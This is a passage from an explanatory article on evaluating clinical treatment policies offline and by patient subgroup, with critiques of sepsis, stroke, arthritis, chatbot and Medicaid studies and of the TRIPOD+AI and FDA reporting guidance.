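where n is the number of patients in the group and ESS is their effective sample size. If the two policies are identical, every weight is 1, ESS equals n and the bound is zero. With 1,000 patients, an ESS of 50 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 0.019, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.14.

The bound still accounts for heavily weighted patients whose reward happens to be zero, even though they add almost nothing to an ordinary sample variance. But the analyst estimates ESS from the same sample, so the bound will also be too low if that sample contains none of the patients who would have had very large weights.

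The last part of the method is a penalty for groups whose effect is too small or too uncertain to act on:

penalty = max(0, α − (|T̂| − c × standard error))

Clinicians set α to the smallest effect they care about. The parameter c controls how much certainty the method requires. With α at 5 points and c at 2, an effect of 20 with a standard error of 4 has no penalty. An effect of 12 with the same standard error has a penalty of 1, and an effect of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 has a penalty of 4. Keramati and colleagues multiply the average penalty by a constant and add it to the loss.

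### A simulation in which diabetics lose

Keramati and colleagues first tested the method on a sepsis simulator that describes patients by four vital signs and whether they have diabetes. At each step, a policy can turn antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off. Discharge counts as 1, death as −1, and still being in hospital at the last step as 0.

Both policies were close to optimal, but the behaviour policy used the ventilator too rarely and the target policy used vasopressors too rarely. The target policy had the higher value overall, whatever the number of steps, but patients with diabetes did worse under it.

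The researchers generated 50,000 patient records under the behaviour policy and compared three versions of their method. These are the average numbers of groups for records of up to 13 steps:

| Version | Groups found |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary sample variance, no penalty | 26 |
| Variance bound, no penalty | 5 |
| Variance bound and penalty | 4 |

Nearly all of the reduction in the number of groups came from the variance bound. Comparing the estimates with the true effects gives stronger evidence than counting groups, since a method that never split the patients would always report one group. The researchers could calculate the true effects by running both policies on the same simulated patients. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true group effect more often in the two versions with the bound, and the full method had the smallest errors.

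The method also identified the patients who were harmed. A 2021 preprint of the paper describes them as having diabetes and an elevated heart rate. However, accuracy fell as records got longer, and the simulation gave the method a very large sample and a behaviour policy that the researchers knew exactly, advantages that hospital data rarely offer.

### Five groups of intensive-care patients

Keramati and colleagues then applied the method to 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 18.4% died. They estimated the behaviour policy from what clinicians did for the 100 most similar patients. They built the target policy in much the same way, but used a random fifth of the training data and judged similarity on only 12 measurements. The target policy is therefore a rougher description of the same clinicians' practice. They kept it close to practice to avoid a very small effective sample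 size.

The target policy had an estimated value of 65.33, 2.43 higher than the clinicians' value, with an effective sample size of 146.8. The paper describes this difference as an increase in the chance of survival. But the scale appears to run from −100 for death to 100 for survival, because 18.4% mortality would then give a value of 63.2, close to the clinicians' implied 62.9. A gain of 2.43 on that scale is only about 1.2 percentage points of survival. The standard error of the gain would be roughly 6.4 on the same scale, so the data can't show that the policy is better even on average.

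The method divided the patients into five groups of at least 1,000. Groups 3, 4 and 5 had positive estimated effects. The figure caption says that groups 1 and 2 "will likely be harmed", while the main text says only that they may see no benefit or possibly a negative effect. The more cautious wording is easier to defend because, as Keramati and colleagues warn, noise affects both the groups the tree forms and the effects estimated for them.

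Errors in the behaviour policy can also create a false group effect. Suppose every patient in a group would have a reward of 63 under either policy. If their weights average 1.1 instead of 1, the estimated effect is +6.3. This could easily happen here because the researchers gave a probability of 0.01 to any treatment that none of the 100 similar patients had received, so the probabilities could add up to more than 1. Reporting the average weight beside each group effect would reveal this error.

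In another test, the target policy put 10% more probability on vasopressors. The estimated effect was negative in three groups, all with scores above 1 on SOFA, a 0-to-24 scale of organ failure. An intensive-care doctor told the researchers that sicker patients might well be at more risk from aggressive vasopressor use.

That agreement is weak support. A SOFA score above 1 is a low threshold for sepsis, whose usual definition requires a rise of at least two points. Confounding would produce the same pattern. Clinicians give vasopressors to the patients in most danger, so a policy that favours vasopressors puts more weight on patients who were already likely to die.

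### Choosing a different policy for each group

*Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) groups past participants by their initial state so that, in each group, the best of several candidate policies beats the behaviour policy by as much as possible. Each new participant then gets the best candidate for their group. A hospital could apply this rule when a patient arrives, but the chosen policy's estimated value would usually be too high because it is the highest of several noisy estimates.

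*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) warns that ranking groups only by their estimated benefit can make decisions unstable. Suppose one group has an estimated gain of 8 points with a standard error of 6, and another has a gain of 5 with a standard error of 1. The first group has the higher estimate, but subtracting one standard error from each leaves 2 and 4, so the second group then ranks higher. The paper describes a method by Jin and colleagues that similarly subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated value when choosing policies.

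### When random treatment beats clinicians

Before comparing policies across groups, an analyst should check that the estimates make sense for policies that are obviously bad. Luo and colleagues did this with sepsis records, comparing ten policies: four from reinforcement learning, their imitation model and the five naive rules that ignore the patient's condition. They scored each policy with nine measures, under three definitions of reward, on the whole test set and on each of the 12 NEWS2 groups. With five training runs each, this made 17,550 evaluations.

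Five of the measures estimate policy value and four measure agreement with clinicians. The table shows two of the value estimates for the whole test set. Survival counts as 100 and death as −100, discounted by 1% per step. The clinicians' average was 61.5.

| Policy | Weighted estimate | Doubly robust estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never give either drug | 84.3 | −0.95 |
| Always give the maximum dose | −89.1 | −0.38 |
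| Choose doses at random | 86.8 | −0.58 |
| Imitate clinicians | 86.7 | −0.54 |
| Deep Q-learning | 87.6 | −0.35 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 89.4 | −0.51 |

Never treating sepsis appears to be much better than what clinicians do. The estimates for the imitation model also look wrong. Its value should be near the clinicians' value, but one estimate is 25 points too high and the other is 62 points too low.

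A possible reason is that very few patients determined the estimate for never treating, which is 84.29 before rounding. With a 1% discount per step, this equals the total reward for a single patient who survives after 18 steps, the longest possible record (100 × 0.99^17 = 84.29). Two of the four reinforcement-learning policies have exactly the same estimate.

Dividing the patients into groups makes this problem worse. These are the weighted estimates for random treatment in each NEWS2 group:

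| Average rate of change in NEWS2 | Less fluctuation | More fluctuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below −0.4 (improving fast) | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| −0.4 to −0.15 | −94.1 | 88.6 |
| −0.15 to 0 | −84.3 | 84.3 |
| 0 to 0.15 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 0.15 to 0.4 | −88.6 | −36.0 |
| above 0.4 (worsening fast) | −92.5 | −68.1 |

Random treatment beats the clinicians in six groups and has a negative value in the other six. In the second row, its value corresponds to near-certain death in one group and near-certain survival in another. Those two groups differ in how much the patients' scores fluctuated, but the clinicians' results in them were almost the same, at 67.5 and 68.7. Most of the numbers again match the discounted reward of a single patient. For example, −88.6 is the discounted reward for a death after 13 steps.

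The group estimates also contradict the overall one. A policy's true overall value is the average of its true group values, weighted by the number of patients in each group. No group has a value above 88.6, so the overall value could be 86.8 only if the six groups with negative values contained almost no patients. But Luo and colleagues split each row at its median fluctuation, so the two groups in a row are about the same size. In the second and third rows, the group with a negative value is about as large as the group with a positive one.

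The ranking of the learned policies also changed between groups. Under a reward based on NEWS2, deep Q-learning had the best weighted estimate of the learned policies on the whole test set, at −3.79, against −4.10 for conservative Q-learning. Among fast improvers with more fluctuation, conservative Q-learning did better, at −1.90 against −2.85. Retraining alone could reverse the ranking on the whole test set, because the estimate for conservative Q-learning had a standard deviation of 1.43 between training runs, so the change in ranking may not mean that these patients need a different policy. A rule that drew doses at random according to their overall frequencies scored −3.78 on the whole test set, slightly better than either policy.

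When a naive policy beats clinicians, Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the estimator may be unreliable. The same doubt applies to the learned policies, whose high values come from the same estimators and records. These results are strong evidence against the estimators in this setting, but they show very little about which policy would help which patients. Measures of agreement with clinicians are more dependable because they don't use importance weights, but they don't measure benefit.

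### A stroke policy whose gain disappeared

Confounding can produce an apparent gain even in a large dataset. In an August 2026 study, Rhee evaluated learned policies for preventing clots after a stroke, using data from 44,894 patients in a South Korean registry. The study covered two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, each with six options that combined anti-clotting drugs and statins. The main outcome was the score at three months on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

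With importance weights, the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the sample, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation instead. The learned policy's estimated gain over clinicians was 0.0069 (p = 0.048). One point on the Rankin scale equals 0.167 in the reward, so the gain was about 0.04 of a point. Rhee takes one full point as the smallest difference that matters clinically.

Rhee then removed baseline prognosis from the reward. A model predicted each patient's outcome from information other than treatment, and the new reward was based on how much better or worse the patient did than predicted. A patient predicted to score 5 who ended at 4 now counted as a success, and one predicted to score 1 who ended at 2 counted as a failure.

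| Outcome used in the reward | Estimated gain | Gain with prognosis removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | 0.0069 (p = 0.048) | 0.0033 (p = 0.132) |
| Three months, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) | 0.0025 (p = 0.291) |
| One year | 0.0133 (p = 0.001) | −0.0004 (p = 0.843) |

The gain therefore fell from 0.0069 under the standard reward to 0.0025 under the fully adjusted one, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

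In principle, removing prognosis should not change the gain, because both policies treat the same patients. Anything in the reward that depends only on their condition at arrival adds equally to both values and cancels out. The fall suggests that the evaluation had counted prognosis as an effect of treatment. Rhee attributes this to sicker patients receiving more intensive treatment and also having worse outcomes. A model that adjusts imperfectly for severity could overestimate the benefit of the treatments that healthier patients tend to get.

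The one-year comparison, with 35,744 patients, is the clearest because the final rewards differ only in what Rhee subtracted from the Rankin score. At three months, the standard reward also included a penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. The adjusted reward dropped both, so some of the fall at three months may come from measuring a different outcome.

The adjustment could also have removed some real benefit. Rhee puts this at no more than 27%. Restoring that much would raise the three-month estimate from 0.0033 to 0.0045, which is still far too small to matter clinically.

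Using separate outcome models for different treatments, Rhee also estimated that the treatment effect was 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones, but offers this only as a hypothesis for a future trial. A ratio can be large even when both effects are tiny, such as 0.0046 and 0.001, and patients with mild strokes have less room to improve. A second method gave a ratio of 3.4, but its estimates of policy value were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

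Across the 20 hospitals, the estimated gain was initially larger where clinicians agreed less with the policy (correlation −0.50). After Rhee removed prognosis from the reward, the correlation nearly disappeared (−0.03). An analyst who had seen only the first result might have told the hospitals with lower agreement to change their prescribing.

All the data come from one registry of specialist hospitals in one country, where clinicians already follow guidelines closely. Learned policies may help more where practice is worse or more varied. The study also provides little evidence about long courses of treatment, since 98.3% of the patient information was the same at both decisions.

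### Simulated patients with known outcomes

Hospital records show how a patient fared under only one course of treatment. A simulator can run two policies on the same patient, which shows directly who gains and who loses from a change in policy. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, June 2026) released a set of such simulators. For sepsis, it fitted a separate model to each of 770 intensive-care patients. Each model combines simplified equations of physiology with a neural network.

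They set aside 70 patients for testing and clustered all the patients by how similar their models' predictions were. They trained three kinds of policy: one for the whole population, one for each cluster and one for each individual patient. The individual policy serves as a best case because it is trained and tested on the same simulator. The table shows the average SOFA score after 96 hours, where lower is better. Fixed timing means the policy acts at regular intervals, while adaptive timing lets it choose when to act next.

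| Policy | SOFA, fixed timing | Patients better off than under the population policy | SOFA, adaptive timing | Patients better off than under the population policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 7.34 | | 7.28 | |
| Cluster | 6.61 | 71.4% | 6.55 | 65.7% |
| Individual | 5.63 | 91.4% | 5.87 | 81.4% |

The cluster policies lowered the average score by about 0.7 points, but 20 of the 70 patients did no better than under the population policy with fixed timing, and 24 did no better with adaptive timing. Not all of these cases show that the patient was in the wrong cluster, because even the individual policies failed to beat the population policy for 6 patients with fixed timing and 13 with adaptive timing. Imperfect training could explain these failures, as could the training objective, which covered drug use and lactate levels as well as the score.

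A policy can improve the average without helping most patients. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained policies on fixed datasets of simulated records and tested them on ten patients. With a cautious form of Q-learning, the cluster policy had a slightly better average than the population policy (7.00 compared with 7.06, where lower is better), but only four of the ten patients did better under it.

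These outcomes are certain only for the simulated patients. Each patient's model comes from a single record of one course of treatment, so its predictions for other treatments depend on the equations and what the network extrapolates. Confounding in the records can carry over into the simulator. Wang and colleagues also trained each policy only once, so some differences between policies may be due to chance.

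The clusters also share a limitation with the NEWS2 groups, because Wang and colleagues assigned even the test patients to clusters using their full records. A doctor would have to guess a new patient's cluster from the first measurements, so the cluster policies would probably do worse in practice than in the simulation.

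## How to plan a breakdown and judge its results

A breakdown is easy to misread because analysts can divide the same test data in hundreds of ways, and some groups will look bad by chance. The best protection is to plan the analysis before seeing any model's test results. A plan for a policy model has seven steps:

1. State what the model is for.
2. Name the strata to score.
3. Count the patients and treatment switches in each stratum.
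4. Include two reference models: one that copies the last treatment and a strong flexible one.
5. Report ranking, calibration and log loss.
6. Resample whole patients to get intervals.
7. Fix the rule for choosing a model.

### Uses, strata and counts

Suppose a group of arthritis clinics has fitted two models to its records, a decision tree with ten leaves and a logistic regression. The clinics have set aside 400 patients for testing, each with ten visits after starting a first biologic or targeted drug. Clinicians switched treatment at 400 of the 4,000 visits.

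The clinics have three uses in mind: explaining to new rheumatologists what leads colleagues to change a drug, standardising the choice of the next drug, and estimating how patients would fare if clinicians switched drugs whenever disease activity was above 10.

For explanation, the main stratum is all visits with disease activity above 10, including those without a switch, so that false alarms count. For standardisation, the main stratum is patients who have had a blood clot, because a JAK inhibitor may be unsafe for them. Off-policy evaluation needs accurate probabilities at every treatment stage. The clinics define the stage by whether the patient is on a first, second or later treatment. The plan uses only facts that clinicians know when they decide, so it leaves out groups based on a patient's later course, such as those who eventually reached remission.

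| Stratum | Patients | Visits | Switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 400 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Disease activity above 10 | 260 | 1,000 | 250 |
| On first treatment | 400 | 2,600 | 230 |
| On second treatment | 225 | 900 | 130 |
| On third or later treatment | 120 | 500 | 40 |
| Previous blood clot | 12 | 120 | 9 |

The counts show which questions the data can answer. If a model picks the right new drug at a share p of n switches, the 95% margin of error is roughly

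margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that is right at 240 of 400 switches scores 60%, give or take 5 points. If it is right at 24 of 40, the score is still 60%, but the margin of error grows to 15 points, so its true accuracy could easily be 50% or 70%. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 92 switches.

The clinics therefore decide not to compare models on the choice of new drug among patients on a third or later treatment. They can still check how often the models predict a switch for these patients, because that estimate is based on all 500 visits and its margin of error is only about 2 points. Patients with a previous clot had only nine switches, too few for a useful percentage, so rheumatologists will read those cases one by one.

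### Reference models and intervals

The copying model must output a probability as well as a prediction. If it assigned a probability of 1 to staying on the same drug, its log loss would be infinite at the first switch. The clinics therefore set the probability of switching to 10% for every patient, which is the overall switching rate. Their flexible model is a recurrent neural network that uses the full history.

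To calculate the intervals, the clinics draw 400 patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and take all ten visits of each. They recalculate every score, repeat the whole process 2,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of results for each score. Drawing visits individually would make the intervals too narrow, because a model that is wrong about a patient at one visit is often wrong at the next. If errors on the same patient have a correlation of 0.1, the 4,000 visits contain as much information as about 2,100 independent ones (4,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.1)).

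To compare two models, the clinics calculate the difference between their scores in each resample. Suppose the network picks the right new drug at 256 of the 400 switches and the tree at 240, a difference of 4 percentage points. Both models faced the same switches, so if only the network was right at 36 of them and only the tree at 20, the margin of error is 3.6 points. Treating the results as if they came from separate patients would give a margin of almost 7 points, because the switches where both models were right or both wrong would add noise.

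These intervals don't account for chance variation in training, so the clinics also repeat the whole analysis on several random splits of the patients, refitting the models each time.

### A rule for each use

The clinics write down these rules before scoring any model:

- For explanation, the model must have no more than ten leaves, and its log loss at visits with disease activity above 10 must be within 0.03 of the network's.
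- For standardisation, the model must not recommend a drug that the reviewing rheumatologists consider unsafe for the patient.
- For off-policy evaluation, the predicted and observed switching rates must be within 3 points of each other at every stage. If several models pass, the clinics take the one with the lowest log loss, but prefer logistic regression to the network if it is within 0.01, so that clinicians can check it for missing confounders.

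The thresholds are judgements, and other clinics could reasonably choose different ones. Writing them down before seeing the results prevents anyone from adjusting them to suit a favourite model.

The first results concern whether the patient switches:

| Model | Log loss, all visits | Log loss, activity above 10 | AUROC, activity above 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | 0.325 | 0.655 | 0.50 |
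| Ten-leaf tree | 0.280 | 0.535 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | 0.274 | 0.516 | 0.69 |
| Recurrent network | 0.271 | 0.510 | 0.70 |

Clinicians switched at 25% of visits by patients with active disease, so a model that gave each of these visits a 25% chance of a switch would have a log loss of 0.562. The tree's log loss is about halfway between that and the network's. Against a weaker baseline, the tree seems to capture most of what the network has learned about these patients, but much of that gain comes from matching the 25% switch rate.

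Calibration by stage shows a larger difference between the two candidates:

| Treatment the patient is on | Observed switching rate | Tree | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| Second | 14.4% | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| Third or later | 8.0% | 13.0% | 8.8% |

The tree overpredicts switching by 5 points (95% interval 2 to 8) among patients on a third or later treatment. Their clinicians may keep them on a drug longer because few alternatives are left, and the tree has no split on the number of treatments a patient has had.

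The clinics choose the tree for explanation. Its log loss is 0.025 higher than the network's, and logistic regression has too many weights to read in full. The clinics tell readers that the tree does not describe patients on a third or later treatment well.

The clinics choose logistic regression for off-policy evaluation because the tree fails the calibration rule. At the 200 visits where patients on a third or later treatment had active disease, clinicians switched 12% of the time, but the tree predicted 25%. Under a policy that always switches at these visits, the tree would give each recorded switch an importance ratio of 4 instead of 8.3. The clinics still have to check the weights for their policy. They may need a milder policy or a shorter period, because few patients will have switched at every such visit.

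They choose neither the tree nor logistic regression for standardisation. Among the nine switches of patients with a previous clot, the tree ranks a JAK inhibitor first at four and logistic regression does so at two. The rheumatologists judge all six recommendations unsafe. Someone who had compared only pooled log loss would probably have chosen the network for every use.

### Thirty-six cells

Suppose a colleague now wants results by sex and three age bands, which makes six subgroups. Crossing them with the three stages, and with switch or no switch, gives 36 cells. If the analyst tests each cell at the 5% level, about 1.8 cells on average will look significant by chance, even if the model is equally good everywhere. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^36, or 84%.

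The cells are also small. The 18 cells with switches would contain 22 switches each on average, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points around an accuracy of 60%. A real 10-point drop in accuracy would usually go unnoticed.

An analyst can correct for multiple tests by requiring stronger evidence in each one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of 36 cells would need a p-value below 0.0014. The margin of error around a result of 24 out of 40 would grow from 15 to 25 percentage points.

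Holm's procedure controls the same risk but is less strict. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05 / m, the next smallest with 0.05 / (m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. Suppose the tree's calibration errors have p-values of 0.001 for third or later treatments, 0.03 for second treatments and 0.98 for first treatments. The error for third or later treatments is statistically significant because 0.001 is below 0.05 / 3. The evidence of an error for second treatments is too weak because 0.03 is above 0.05 / 2, so the procedure stops there.

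Correcting for multiple comparisons only works if the analyst counts every comparison, including unreported ones. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, warn that finding and testing groups on the same data overstates the evidence. The problem is worst for small groups, which are hard to measure and easy to find by chance. If the clinics notice an unplanned failure, such as poor predictions for men over 75, they should report it as a hypothesis and test it on new patients.

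### Borrowing information across small groups

Partial pooling improves the estimates themselves by moving each group's result towards the overall average, more so for small groups. In its simplest form,

pooled estimate = k × group result + (1 − k) × overall result

k = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the group's result and τ is the standard deviation of the true results across groups.

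Suppose the tree picks the right new drug at 60% of all switches but at 40% of switches away from a JAK inhibitor (16 of 40). The standard error of the 40% is 7.7 points. If true accuracy varies between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, k is 0.29 and the pooled estimate is 54%. If the 40% had come from 400 switches, k would be 0.81 and the pooled estimate would be 44%.

Pooling prevents a few unlucky cases from making a group look terrible, but it can hide a real failure. If the tree's true accuracy in that group is 40%, an estimate of 54% is 14 percentage points too high. Bi and colleagues note that too much pooling biases the estimates, while too little leaves them unstable. The value of τ is also uncertain when there are few groups. Analysts should therefore report the raw result and the number of cases beside the pooled estimate.

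### Harm to a subgroup, from seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) studies a health-coaching chatbot that uses data from people's wearable devices. The chatbot has tools for searching the web, running code and sending email. Seven students used it and rated 280 of its responses. The paper uses off-policy evaluation to compare always using a tool with never using one, and divides the users by health literacy and by self-efficacy (confidence in handling problems).

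| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Change in task score | Change in satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Ozolcer and Bae conclude that always using tools raises the average but harms users with low literacy and high self-efficacy. Their study had seven people in four groups, so at least one group had at most one member. When only one person has a trait, an evaluator cannot separate the trait's effect from that person's habits, however many responses the person rates.

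The group results have no confidence intervals. For the overall results, the researchers resampled the 23 sessions instead of the seven students, which treats sessions with the same student as independent. The group and overall results are also hard to reconcile, because the task score rose in three of the four groups but fell overall, from 0.328 to 0.229. If these were ordinary averages, the group whose score fell would need at least 55% of the responses to produce a drop that large. The estimates use importance weights, which may explain the discrepancy, but unstable weights would also make the estimates less reliable.

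The average improves only on a combined score that weights satisfaction and task results differently by literacy. The researchers acknowledge that their sample limits statistical conclusions. Their advice to report results for each type of user is sensible, but the harm they report is only a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

### Patients of unknown sex counted as men

A large sample does not make up for poorly chosen groups. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Care coordinators decided, for example, how to contact a patient or whether to refer them to a specialised service. Emergency visits and hospital admissions counted as negative rewards.

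The average total reward was −0.195 for men and −0.184 for women, with a p-value below 0.001. But the researchers counted patients of unknown sex as men, which they call a conservative choice, and do not report how many there were. If a fifth of the patients counted as men were of unknown sex and averaged −0.236, the rest would have the same average as the women. That is not far-fetched, since the averages for racial groups ranged from −0.150 to −0.218. The researchers should have put patients of unknown sex in a separate group.

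The counts by sex add up to 168,126, but those by age and by race each add up to about 266,000. The paper does not explain the difference. Some patients may appear more than once.

The rewards are also those recorded under existing care, so they show which patients had more emergencies, not which patients a new policy would help. Basu and colleagues describe their tests as descriptive and avoid causal claims. A more basic problem is that their imitation model matched the recorded action 11.1% of the time, the same rate as random guessing among the nine possible actions. Comparing the model with a simple baseline would have revealed this.

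### Similar scores for different patients

The July 2026 study *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* tested whether the choice of grouping method changes who gets priority. It used several methods to group people and rank the groups by the estimated benefit of hypothetically moving 70% of eligible people out of a harmful state, such as obesity. No clinician can prescribe such a change directly, so the study is more informative about the stability of rankings than about care.

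The score is the estimated share of people who would avoid the bad outcome, which was diabetes in the first two rows and disturbed sleep in the third.

| Hypothetical change | Leading method | Its score | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obesity | Gaussian mixture | 0.799 | 0.759 |
| High glucose | Fuzzy clustering | 0.735 | 0.722 |
| History of smoking | K-means | 0.775 | 0.768 |

A different method led each time. When the researchers compared the methods on the same resampled people, every 95% interval for a difference between methods included zero, and no difference was significant after Holm's correction. Repeating the analysis on other random splits changed the scores by more than the typical difference between methods. Choosing the best method from a single row would therefore mostly reflect chance.

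The methods also selected different people to target. For smoking, the lists from fuzzy clustering and the Gaussian mixture had an overlap of 0.51, measured as the number of people on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists that each contained a random 70% of the same population would have an expected overlap of 0.49 / 0.91, or 0.54. The two methods' lists therefore overlapped no more than random lists would, although the methods' overall scores were nearly equal.

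The result also depended on how uncertainty was handled. A strict rule admitted a group only if a lower bound on its benefit, corrected for the number of groups, was above zero. For glucose, this rule admitted no groups, while partial pooling left the original choices unchanged. A plan therefore has to specify the correction method, because choosing it afterwards could decide the result.

### Will enough cuts always find a failure?

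A developer could object that breakdowns are unfair because no model can pass enough of them. A model will fail in some small groups by chance, and in large groups even trivial differences will be statistically significant, as with the gap of 0.01 between men and women in the Medicaid data. Even the best possible model usually performs differently across subgroups, so there will nearly always be a real difference to find.

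The objection applies to unlimited searches, but not to a short list of strata chosen for a stated use. The arthritis clinics tested three stages because an error at any of them would distort the weights, and they set a 3-point limit in advance. Under such a rule, a statistically significant difference does not count against a model if it is too small to affect the decision.

Some failures also need no significance test. A single recommendation of an unsafe drug is a fault in a standardised rule, even if the model makes no other mistake. The six cases in the arthritis example would be just as worrying if the rheumatologists had found them by accident.

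The reverse mistake is to treat finding no significant failure as proof that the model works. A cell with 22 switches would usually show no significant failure even if accuracy there were 10 points lower than elsewhere. To claim that a model is good enough for a group, an analyst should show that the whole interval for its score lies above the minimum acceptable value, which will often be impossible in small groups.

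### What reporting standards and regulators ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides the main reporting standard for clinical prediction models, a 27-item checklist. Researchers who follow it should report performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups (eg, sociodemographic)". They should also justify the sample size, explain their choice of performance measures, and say where to find the study protocol or that they did not prepare one. The checklist covers what to report, not how to evaluate a model, and Collins and colleagues say it is not a tool for judging quality. They wrote it for models that predict a diagnosis or a health outcome, so parts of it fit a model of clinicians' choices only loosely.

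In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. The FDA warns that when a company evaluates only the total population, acceptable performance in some subgroups may hide lower performance in others. It says breakdowns by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, geographic site and data-collection equipment are generally appropriate, and it asks for confidence intervals for all performance estimates. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft also recommends specifying the subgroup analysis in advance in a statistical analysis plan.

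| | TRIPOD+AI | FDA draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient subgroups | yes | yes |
| Differences between hospitals or sites | yes, if examined | yes |
| Confidence intervals | yes | yes |
| Plan written in advance | say whether a protocol exists | recommended |
| Critical states | not mentioned | only disease severity |
| Stages of treatment | not mentioned | not mentioned |

The guidance is still a draft, which the notice in the Federal Register (2025) described as neither final nor for implementation. The FDA put the final version on the second-tier list of its priorities for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finishing it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. The final version will contain recommendations, not binding rules. It will apply to products that companies submit for marketing, but not to models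 that researchers use only to study practice.

Disease severity is the closest concept to a critical state in either document, but it describes the patient rather than how much depends on the decision. Researchers can meet the TRIPOD+AI item by naming visits with active disease, or first treatment decisions, as key subgroups, but a study that reported results only by age, sex and race would also meet it.
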